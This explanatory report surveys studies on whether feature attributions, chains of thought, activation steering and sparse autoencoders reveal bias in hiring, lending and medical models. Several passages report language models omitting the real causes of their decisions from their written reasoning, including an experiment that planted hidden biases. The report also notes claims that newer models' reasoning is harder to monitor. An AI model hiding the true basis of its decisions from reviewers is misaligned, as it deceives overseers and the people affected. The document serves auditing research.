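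Improving individual fairness can also worsen group fairness. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of the comments with the identity words swapped, its individual unfairness on race fell from 3.17 to 0.50, but the gap between the two racial groups in the share of toxic comments it missed rose from about 10 percentage points to 18. Real comments about Black and white people differ in more than the identity words, so a model can pass every swap test and still miss a larger share of the toxic comments about one group. Detecting this requires correct labels and comparing error rates between the groups.

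### Training against the explanation

Attributions were more successful as a tool for changing models. During training, a model adjusts itself to reduce a number that measures its errors. Wang and colleagues added a penalty:

total = errors on the task + α × attributions on identity words

A larger α more strongly discourages the model from relying on those words. The researchers tried values from 0.01 to 100 for most methods and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness on held-out comments.

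The penalty consistently reduced the difference between groups in the share of toxic comments missed, and most methods reduced accuracy only slightly. For race, the penalty also reduced individual unfairness. One gradient-based penalty lowered BERT's score from more than 3 points to about 1.5. Training on swapped copies, which needs no explanations, lowered it to about 0.5, and combining the two lowered it almost to zero. Training on swapped copies was therefore better than the penalty alone for passing a swap test, but it widened a gap in errors that the penalty narrowed.

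Earlier, Dimanov and colleagues had found that reducing a model's reliance on sensitive inputs could make it less accurate and less fair. Wang and colleagues attributed the difference in results to tuning, because Dimanov's team had chosen the penalty's strength by accuracy alone.

Training a model to have innocent explanations may improve the explanations more than it improves the model. Wang and colleagues checked for this by repeating their detection test on the retrained BERT models. Attention-based explanations became much worse at finding the remaining bias, especially in models trained with an attention-based penalty. Occlusion and most of the gradient methods that combine values by size still worked. An examiner should therefore avoid the method that the developer trained against, or use swaps. These researchers were trying to remove the bias, and a company trying to hide it might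 defeat more methods.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

LIME's simple imitation of a model can fit some people better than others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often an imitation gave the same answer as the original model. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four public datasets. For LIME, the average differences between groups, in percentage points, were:

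| Prediction | Groups | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 20.6 | 2.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 12.2 | 1.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race | 2.4 | 0.3 |

On the first two datasets, the differences between groups were much larger for the neural networks than for the logistic regressions, probably because LIME's linear formula is more similar to a logistic regression. An average over everyone would have hidden these differences. In the bar-exam data, LIME's agreement with the neural network was 21.4 points below average for the racial group where agreement was lowest.

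SHAP showed no such differences when it used every input, because its attributions add up exactly to the model's output. Differences appeared once the researchers limited it to fewer inputs. This matters because a letter to a rejected applicant usually lists only a few reasons.

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that when an imitation's average error differs between two groups, the gap it shows between them is wrong by exactly that difference. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 42% of women, and the imitation approves 58% and 50%. The imitation is 2 points too low for men and 8 points too high for women, a difference of 10, so it shows a gap of 8 points instead of 18. An auditor who examined only the imitation would think the model much fairer than it is.

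In their experiments, this distortion was usually small. On the income data, LIME's average error differed by only 0.8 points between the sexes, even though its agreement with the neural network differed by 20.6. The bigger problem there is that individuals in one group are more likely to get an explanation that doesn't fit the decision about them. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. Retraining LIME to concentrate on its own mistakes narrowed the differences on three of the four datasets but did not remove them.

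Unequal explanations have since become their own research field. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* surveys more than 300 publications from 2016 to 2025 and describes new training methods that penalise a model when its explanations differ between groups. It also warns that equally good explanations for every group would not make the model fair.

### When methods disagree

In practice there is no planted bias to check against, so an analyst might run several methods to see whether they agree, but they often don't. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports on 25 practitioners who typically looked at the top five to ten inputs for a prediction. Eighteen of the practitioners also paid close attention to the order, so two methods that ranked the same inputs differently counted as disagreeing. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,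 a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks found median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 means the same order.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, as interventional and conditional SHAP do. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) used simulations to study misreadings caused by the choice of baseline, the reference input a method compares the case with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking first whether two methods explain the same output in the same terms, and then whether they fill in unknown inputs the same way. A method is unstable only if its ranking of the inputs changes between runs with the same settings.

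*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make analysts' work easier, but it would not guarantee that the explanations are accurate. Two methods can agree that postcode matters most without either showing that it is a proxy for race.

A natural way to settle a disagreement is to ask which explanation is more faithful to the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that this can fail too, because common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Here is a made-up example. A model refuses a loan with a refusal score of 0.9. One explanation names the applicant's debt as the reason and the other names her income. To test them, an analyst replaces some of her details with those of a typical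 approved applicant:

| | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Score if only this detail stays hers | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Score if only this detail is replaced | 0.8 | 0.5 |

One test, sufficiency, measures whether the named reason is enough to support the refusal by itself. Debt does better on this test because it keeps the score at 0.5. Another, comprehensiveness, measures whether the refusal depends on the named reason. Income does better on this one because replacing it lowers the score by 0.4, compared with 0.1 for debt. The results can differ in this way if low income matters mainly in combination with something else, such as a short time in the current job.

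Shanklin and colleagues compared eight such tests and argue that no single one is correct. "The reason was debt" can mean that debt was enough for a refusal or that the refusal depended on it, and people have to decide which meaning they want. Shanklin and colleagues apply this argument to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for credit-refusal notices. The procedure divides the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among groups of inputs, and reports the largest shares as the reasons. They find that the purpose and rules of the notices justify some of the procedure's choices but leave others open. A lender could therefore pick a test that its explanations pass, much as a provider can pick the fairness measure on which its system looks best.

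A good result on these tests also doesn't mean that a method finds bias. Wang and colleagues tested their attribution methods for BERT on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The method with the best scores, DecompX, had a correlation of 0.40 with individual unfairness. Occlusion without direction was nearly the worst on comprehensiveness but had the highest correlation, 0.66. The faithfulness tests mask words and cover every word in a comment, while the bias test swaps only identity words. A regulator that wants explanations to reveal bias would have to test them for that specifically.

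### What the tester has to know

In the tests where attributions did well, the tester had already named the attribute or signal, it was visible in the input as a word or a tag, and the comparison stayed within one model. Attributions did badly when the tester did not suspect the fault, when the fault was spread across the whole image, and when the tester needed to know how severe the bias was or which of several models was fairest.

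Even a tester who knows which attribute to check can misuse feature attributions. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested his own auditing tool on census records, treating a high income as a successful job application. He looked for decisions that changed when he replaced a person's sex, race and age group with those of the favoured groups. Given one decision that changed and one that didn't, the share of the total attribution that fell on these inputs was higher for the changed one only 26.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

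A feature's share of the influences on a score doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose the pass mark is 60. A candidate who scored 20 may have lost 5 points because of her sex. Those points may be a large share if few other features influenced her score, but she would have failed anyway. A candidate who scored 58 after losing 3 points for the same reason would otherwise have passed. Barach's tool ranks decisions by how far the replacement moves the score, and it was right 96.3% of the time. The test favored the tool, because he used the same replacement to define which decisions had changed.

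Correcting the decisions that Barach's tool flagged brought the groups' selection rates much closer together, but not close enough to meet the four-fifths rule. He explains that the inputs he had classed as legitimate (education, weekly hours and type of employment) still carried information about the protected groups. The tool can't detect bias that comes through a proxy that isn't on its list.

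Attributions have the same weakness with indirect bias. An attribution may correctly show that a postcode had a large influence on a decision, but the analyst has to suspect that the postcode stands in for ethnicity. Comparing refusal rates by ethnicity would reveal the gap even if nobody had thought about postcodes.

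## Experiments on language models: stated reasons and internal activations

An employer can have a language model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it accepts or rejects an applicant. Anyone can read this reasoning for signs of bias without choosing beforehand which attribute to check, but in experiments from 2025 and 2026 it mostly failed to reveal bias. Models changed their decisions when researchers changed an applicant's race or sex, but they rarely gave race or sex as a reason. Their activations contained more evidence, though even with activations, researchers did better at removing biases they had already measured than at discovering new ones.

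### What models leave out of their reasoning

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought can omit the real cause of an answer. They biased models towards particular answers by adding irrelevant cues to prompts, and the models wrote plausible arguments for those answers without mentioning the cues.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such omissions. They had seven models from 2025 decide whom to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit to university. For each task, another language model read 30 sample applications and suggested characteristics that might affect the decision, without seeing the seven models' answers. The software then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one characteristic, and compared the decisions.

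The statistical test uses only pairs in which the decision changed. If religion made no difference, a model should favour each version about equally often. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants, or about 93 extra approvals in 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and a minor weakness for the other.

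Arcuschin and colleagues counted a bias as unmentioned if the model cited the characteristic in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. They found such biases in every model:

| Task | Applications | Models favouring women | Models favouring racial or ethnic minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

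None of the unmentioned biases favoured men or a racial majority. The gaps were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, and about a third of the confidence intervals included zero, so the overall pattern is more certain than any single result. The search also found biases that an auditor might not have thought of. Three models favoured loan applicants with better English, two favoured applications in a formal tone, and one favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it.

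To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed one model to favour or penalise certain characteristics without mentioning them in its reasoning. The software detected 34 of the 40 planted biases and, for all 34, correctly identified whether the model favoured or penalised the characteristic. It can miss any characteristic that the other language model doesn't suggest. It also relies on that model to change only one characteristic at a time in the applications, and the researchers discarded 42% of the suggested characteristics because the rewritten applications differed in other ways too.

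This is an output audit that checks for an unusually long list of possible biases. It found the biases by comparing decisions, and used the chains of thought only to establish which biases a person reading the reasoning would have missed.

### When a model does mention race

One of the seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned race and sex much more often than the others. It mentioned one characteristic related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. For example, it noted that an applicant's name suggested she belonged to an underrepresented minority.

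That makes Grok look more honest, but the evidence is limited. Arcuschin and colleagues found 30 unmentioned biases across the other six models and ruled out 27 of them for Grok. Only 10 of the 27 were ruled out because Grok mentioned the characteristic. The other 17 were ruled out because the characteristic had no significant effect on its decisions.

Mentioning race is also different from disclosing its influence. In loan decisions, Grok often noted an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant. The researchers' definition counts this as a mention even if the background did change the decision. A reviewer who believed the disclaimer could therefore overlook a real bias. Treating every mention as a warning would flag most of Grok's decisions, including many that race didn't affect. To find out whether race affected a decision, the reviewer would have to change the applicant's race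 and run the model again.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to reduce the number of biases it leaves unmentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which has had such training, with a related model that hasn't, and found the same number of unmentioned biases in both on the loan task.

The written reasoning of newer models may reveal even less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding is about discrimination, but a model that can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning can presumably also favour a candidate without any written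 sign of it.

### Hiring decisions with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had already found by hand that models show gender and racial bias in hiring. In a paired test, they gave each of 111 real résumés from information technology workers different names and pronouns, which suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. A model then decided whether to interview each candidate.

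Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate nearly eliminated such gaps. Karvonen and Marks got the same result with short prompts. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt still contained one of four instructions against bias.

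With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points when averaged across the four instructions, and by up to 15 points with a single instruction. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, was 2 points with the short prompt and 11 points with details about Meta.

Small changes to the prompt could create or remove a racial gap. When Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, the details about Meta produced gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote a short justification first, then returned when the prompt also demanded a top candidate. For that last test, Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. An auditor who tested only the prompt that asked for a justification, without the demand for a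 top candidate, would have found no gap in any of the three models.

It is unclear why the gaps favoured Black and female candidates. One of the four instructions explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was the cause, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted that language.

For the tests with a statistically significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the written justifications for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found any mention of race or gender.

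Those justifications were a sentence or two long, so the models had little room to explain their decisions. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning, in a test where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 of the résumés, changing the name and pronoun changed its decision, but its reasoning never mentioned this.

In one of these pairs, the candidate was named either Tamika Williams or Todd Baker. The résumé described an electrical engineering degree and about 20 years of technical work, mostly for the military and government. For Williams, the model wrote that her core skills would transfer to a private company and recommended an interview. For Baker, it wrote that the same background might not put him in the top tier and rejected him. Either assessment would seem reasonable on its own. The problem is visible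 only when the two are compared, and a rejected applicant never sees the other assessment.

### How the correction works

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias by changing the models' activations. An activation is a long list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space. Their method assumes that a model represents race roughly as a direction in that space, along which texts about Black people and texts about white people differ on average. At each layer of the model, the correction has four steps:

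1. Run the model on short texts about people from each group, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much it usually varies, so that a few very large numbers don't dominate, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives the direction, u.
3. Measure how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, b.
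4. When the model reads a résumé, shift every activation v along u until it lies at the midpoint:

corrected v = v − (component of v along u − b) × u

Suppose the average component is 3 for texts about white people and 1 for texts about Black people, so that b is 2. An activation with a component of 2.7 moves down by 0.7, and one with a component of 0.8 moves up by 1.2. Both end at 2, so the next layer can't distinguish them along this direction. The model loses any useful information that lies along u, but it keeps everything it represents in other directions, which should include most of the information about the candidate's experience.

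Karvonen and Marks applied the correction for race and gender in every layer and at every token. They chose the midpoint because the simpler method of setting the component to zero left some models unable to give valid answers. They derived the correction from short invented scenarios in an earlier study rather than from résumés, so it had to work on material quite unlike the examples it came from.

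### What the correction changed

The correction usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. Its cost varied between the four open models that Karvonen and Marks tested. The table shows their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates they accepted in the realistic hiring tests:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
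|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Two models lost a negligible amount of general knowledge, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points, and its acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain this increase. Raising one group's rate to match the other's increases the average by half the gap, or at most 7.5 points in this study. The correction must therefore have made this model more lenient in general. An employer who used it would interview about a quarter more people, which might matter more to the company than the bias did.

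The correction also helped explain one of the gaps. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one of similar standing, such as Georgetown. Models favoured the candidates from historically Black colleges. This gap alone didn't show that race was the cause, because a college can signal other things. But the correction, which came from texts with explicit clues to race, removed most of this gap too. This is fairly good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, and comparing interview rates could not have provided it.

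In the rest of the study, the researchers detected the bias by testing paired résumés, not through interpretability. They found no sign of it when they read the model's reasoning. Changing the activations reduced the gaps, but the researchers knew this only because they ran the paired résumés again. They also had to decide in advance to look for race and gender bias, because the first step of the correction needs texts about each group.

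The correction makes a model treat a man and a woman alike when their résumés are the same, but it doesn't remove indirect bias, such as a preference for long careers that disadvantages women. The study also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts had no detailed job descriptions.

An employer that uses a closed model through a commercial AI service can't access the activations, so it would depend on the provider to apply the correction. Anyone who can submit résumés to the model can run the paired test.

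### Equal mortgage decisions, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, examined the internals of a model whose decisions were already equal, whereas Karvonen and Marks had started with unequal decisions and looked for a remedy inside the model. Tripathy and Buckmann work at the Bank of England, but their paper is a preliminary draft that gives their own views, not the Bank's.

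The researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. Gemma-3 12B, one of the models in the hiring study, had to approve or deny each application. It approved 27.27% of those with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name, so an ordinary audit of the model's outputs would have found no racial bias.

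Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations when the model was about to answer. In each layer, they subtracted the activation for the white name from the one for the Black name and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race as it processes an application, and suppresses it just before answering.

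Relative to the size of the activations, the average difference between the names hardly changed. It was about 1% both in layer 24, where the absolute difference began to grow, and in layer 46, where it peaked. Activations in general must therefore have also grown a great deal between those layers.

To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers used steering. They added a multiple of it to the activations for one application and checked whether the answer changed:

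steered activation = original activation ± strength × average difference

A plus sign pushes the application towards the Black names, and a minus sign towards the white names. The researchers selected 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 white-named applications and 31 Black-named ones. When they pushed the 32 approved white-named applications towards the Black names in layers 18 to 24 at the highest strength, the model denied nearly all of them.

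The effect was much weaker in the other direction, when the researchers pushed approved Black-named applications towards the white names. Pushing denied applications in either direction turned few of them into approvals. If the model simply associated white names with good credit, a push towards white names should have turned some denials into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the model learned a more complicated relationship between race and creditworthiness during training, and learned to suppress it more in one direction than in the other.

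A second model, Qwen2.5-14B, also made equal decisions across groups, but steering worked best on the Black-named applications and in later layers. The asymmetry therefore depends on the model, so a regulator couldn't use the Gemma-3 result to predict which group other models might harm.

### Whether strong steering resembles real use

The steering may have been too strong for these results to reveal anything about normal decisions. A strength of 1 adds the average difference that changing the name makes to the activations, but the nonzero strengths in the experiment ranged from 5 to 40. In layer 24, the average difference is about 1% of the size of an activation, so a strength of 40 adds about 40% of that size. An applicant's name may never have such a large effect in practice. When Tripathy and Buckmann changed the name itself, fewer than 2% of decisions changed.

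Strong steering can disrupt how a model works. In a third model, Llama-3.1 8B, the researchers could not reliably flip decisions. In the layers where steering had an effect, the model gave less than half of its total probability to the two permitted answers, so it had largely stopped following the instructions. They consider this a limit of their method, possibly due to the model's small size, and not evidence that Llama is less biased.

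They also ran placebo tests to check whether any change of name would produce similar results. They paired white names with other white names, and Black names with other Black names, then repeated the analysis. The average differences were much smaller, and far fewer approvals flipped. The original results therefore depended on comparing names across races.

But the placebo differences were also shorter, so multiplying them by the same strength gave a weaker push. A stricter test would add a random push of the same length as the racial one. An equally long push in the opposite direction, which moved approved Black-named applications towards the white names, flipped far fewer decisions. This partly addresses the weakness, because it shows that the direction of the push mattered in Gemma-3 as well as its size.

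Steering had little effect in the late layers, where the difference between the names was largest. When Tripathy and Buckmann instead added the difference from layer 46 in layer 24, a strength of only 10 turned all 32 approvals into denials. They infer that the late layers carry a strong signal about race that the model has learned not to use. However, the difference from layer 46 is much longer than the one from layer 24, so adding it at a strength of 10 does not necessarily change the activations less than adding the layer 24 difference at a higher strength.

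The experiment shows that Gemma-3 contains information related to race that can change mortgage decisions under artificial conditions. It remains unclear whether any real application would create those conditions. Karvonen and Marks's correction is less vulnerable to this objection because it moves activations to a point between the two groups' averages instead of far beyond either.

### Sparse autoencoders and social bias

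To find out what the difference in activations consisted of, Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders to split Gemma-3's activations in four layers into features, and looked for those that differed most between Black and white names. None of the top features had a label related to race. Information about race may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it. An examiner who searched the list of features for race would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't representing it.

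*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) reports more success in medicine. Ahsan and Wallace ran hospital discharge notes through two small Gemma-2 models and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a feature that responded to phrases such as "African American". It also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

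The researchers had to start from race, but through the feature they found associations with cocaine and imprisonment that they had not specified, so this counts as a discovery. An output audit could have tested for a link between race and cocaine only if someone had thought to look for it.

Ahsan and Wallace next strengthened the feature while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The prompt required the models to state the patient's race before answering. With the feature strengthened, they usually wrote that the patient was African American, but the reasoning that followed never mentioned race.

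These increases probably exaggerate what would happen in normal use, because the researchers chose the steering strength that produced the most "yes" answers without making the text too unnatural. That is a sensible way to test whether a feature can affect decisions, but it doesn't measure how much the feature usually affects them.

Removing the feature had mixed results. In a simple task, the models invented 500 patients with a given condition, and most of the patients were Black. The table shows the share of Black patients with no intervention, with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and with the feature removed:

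| Condition | Model | No intervention | Instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma-2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The researchers then turned to more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether he might be abusing cocaine, or whether a patient should get pain medication. They ran each case once with a Black patient and once with a white one, and measured how strongly the model leaned towards "yes". All five combinations of task and model showed a significant racial difference. This time they removed every feature related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, but the difference narrowed only slightly in two of the five combinations and not at all in the others. Telling the model to make no assumptions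 based on race significantly reduced the difference in four of the five. In the cocaine task, the instruction overcorrected, and the model leaned more towards "yes" for white patients than for Black ones.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases the models mix race with medical concepts, so no small set of features contains it. If so, removing race completely would also remove information that a doctor needs. Karvonen and Marks may have succeeded where this approach failed because they removed the entire average difference between groups, whatever it consisted of, instead of a few features labeled as related to race, but the models and tasks differed too much to be sure. The instruction that did well here may not be reliable, since Karvonen and Marks found that similar instructions failed once the hiring prompts became more realistic.

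The published descriptions of features can mislead. One feature in Gemma-2 was described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to replacement heart valves. Ahsan and Wallace had to write new descriptions from medical texts before they could use the features. An auditor of a hiring system might have to write new descriptions from CVs.

Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for stereotypes without testing any decisions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, Simbeck and Mahran (2025) gave five models short sentences about five religions, such as "This is the Quran", and others about terrorism and extremism. They counted the features that responded to both. Islam had the largest overlap with violence in all five models, between 9% and 22% above the average for the five religions. In Gemma-2 9B, Islam shared 22 features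 with the sentences about violence, while each of the other religions shared 17.

The pattern was consistent, but the differences were sometimes small. In Llama-3.1 8B, Islam shared 12 features and three other religions shared 11. A second measure was less consistent. Simbeck and Mahran looked for words about crime in the texts that most strongly activated each religion's features. Islam ranked first in the three Gemma models, but Hinduism did in GPT-2 and Llama.

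The same researchers also tried to trace such associations to the training data. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model on 37 novels by eighteenth- and nineteenth-century women, including Jane Austen and the Brontës, and found that features for gender and family were especially prominent. This suggests that features can reflect the themes of a model's training texts. Neither study tried to determine whether they also predict unfair decisions.

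### Turning activations into text

A newer kind of tool describes activations in sentences, so an auditor would not have to interpret thousands of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic used in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original.

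The descriptions can include traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. In hiring, a tool like this might reveal that a model had inferred a candidate's sex from a CV without a name. To establish whether the model used this information, someone would still have to change the clues to the candidate's sex and compare the decisions.

The descriptions might also be wrong. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful or easily understood descriptions, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In Anthropic's statement of December 2026, Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying methods that inspect activations directly has become more urgent because written reasoning may reveal less and less. His team focuses mostly on misbehaviour such as hacking and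 covering up forbidden actions. A regulator would need separate evidence that such tools can detect discrimination.

### Whether an unused association is a bias

Tripathy and Buckmann describe Gemma-3 as having a latent bias, even though its mortgage decisions were equal. Arcuschin and colleagues instead define a bias as a systematic change in decisions caused by some characteristic, whether or not the change is unfair. By that definition, Gemma-3 showed no racial bias in the mortgage test.

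Simbeck and Mahran argue that a model can cause harm through the way it organises information, even if it never writes a prejudiced sentence. Their example is a recommendation system that inherits a link between Islam and violence. But an audit of the system's recommendations could detect whether Muslims received different ones, and if everyone received the same ones, it is hard to identify who would be harmed.

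There are also good reasons for a model to represent race. It has to understand race to recognise racial harassment in an employee's complaint. Ahsan and Wallace chose not to make their models blind to race, because some medical information is associated with it. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, a 2025 study of bias in language models, likewise aims to remove stereotypes while preserving a model's ability to recognise demographic groups. A test that treated every internal difference between Black and white names as a bias would fail any model that understood what the names suggest about race.

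The better argument for taking internal associations seriously is that a model may act on them in other circumstances. The mortgage applications contained only a name, a county and four financial details. In the hiring study, Gemma-3 12B also seemed fair when the prompts were short, but became biased when Karvonen and Marks added information about a company. Equal decisions on such short applications are therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave with a real lender's instructions and documents.

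But the activations are a poor guide to how a model would behave in another task. Steering Gemma-3 towards Black names caused it to deny mortgages, while in the hiring study the same model favoured Black candidates. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different, but an employer who relied on the mortgage experiment would have looked for bias against the wrong group.

Internal tests would be more valuable if they could predict which models will become biased in realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks report an early attempt at this in an appendix. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most influenced each model's answers to simple prompts, on which the models appeared unbiased. Models with more features related to race or gender among the most influential ones tended to show larger gaps in the realistic tests. But the researchers had only a few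 models and many ways to do the analysis, and they warn that the pattern may not be real. When they tried to predict which instructions against bias would fail, the results were inconsistent.

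## Experiments on whether people spot and correct bias when shown explanations

Lenders, employers and hospitals often pass an AI's output to a staff member who can overrule it. Supporters of explanations hope that this person will read why the AI turned someone down, notice a discriminatory reason and change the decision. To test this, researchers build a deliberately biased AI, show its explanations to some people but not others, and compare their decisions. In these experiments, people sometimes noticed the bias, but explanations did not make them better at telling which recommendations to overrule. In a lending experiment, the explanations made people's decisions more biased.

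An early study, *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), was more encouraging. It found that showing people how a system had treated similar cases helped them notice unfair differences. The paper describes explanations as "enabling people to identify and address fairness and other issues". But the study measured how fair people thought the system was, so it could support the claim that explanations help people identify these issues, though not that they help people address them.

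### A lending AI biased against women

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) measured whether people spot bias and whether they correct it when shown explanations. The researchers started with about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, a website for small loans. The records did not include sex, which US lenders may not consider, so the researchers invented a sex for each applicant, making 40% of women and 60% of men repay on time. They then trained simple models to predict repayment. One version used the applicant's sex, which created direct bias. The other used the applicant's college instead, which created indirect bias because some were women's colleges.

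The analysis covered 350 Americans recruited online. Each judged ten loan applicants in each of two rounds. For each applicant, they saw the AI's prediction, the size and purpose of the loan, the applicant's job, employment status and state, and either the applicant's sex or college. In each round, the AI predicted on-time repayment for three of five men and two of five women, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. Of the participants, 206 also saw a bar chart of how much each input had counted for or against the applicant. The other 144 saw no explanation.

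The researchers did not mention fairness until after the first round, when they told everyone that the AI had failed the four-fifths rule. They also told some participants with the college version which colleges were associated with women, and gave the others with that version only a general warning about proxies. Counting the other version of the AI, this made three conditions. Each was run with and without explanations, giving six groups of 45 to 69 people.

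The table shows how explanations alone changed the results in the first round. A prediction of on-time repayment counts as an approval:

| | AI used sex | AI used college |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness, from 1 to 5 | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Approval rate for women | −13 points | −7 points |
| Approval rate for men | −4 points (not significant) | 0 |
| Selection-rate ratio | −0.13 | −0.10 |

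Explanations helped people notice direct bias. When the chart showed sex counting against women, participants rated the AI much less fair, and they were 33 percentage points more likely to give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. When the chart showed a college instead of sex, explanations had no significant effect on either measure.

Yet participants approved fewer women in both cases, whether or not they had noticed anything. The fall of 0.13 is as large as the gap between the AI's own ratio and the four-fifths threshold. Participants in every group still made fairer decisions than the AI alone, so the explanations removed only part of the benefit of involving a human.

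Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people justify the AI's predictions instead of questioning them, and the participants' written comments fit this. Without explanations, people judged colleges by their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, some wrote that a women's college was not good or that a mixed college was good, although the researchers had picked colleges with similar rankings. In the version that used sex, many participants wrote that they had tried to ignore it. Those who mentioned sex when judging a woman tended to approve her or stay neutral, so most of the extra refusals probably came from people who did not mention it.

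The explanations raised accuracy by 4 percentage points for the AI that used sex and by 2 points for the one that used college, which a lender that tracked only accuracy would have considered a success. But the researchers had built the bias into the repayment records as well as the model, so anyone who turned down more women would tend to score better. Whether the higher accuracy justifies the refusals depends on whether the records reflect real differences or past unfairness.

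In a 2023 study that Goyal and colleagues cite, Wang, Liang and Yin found the same effect in a simulated rental housing market. Explanations of a biased AI led people to make less fair decisions, even after the researchers removed the AI.

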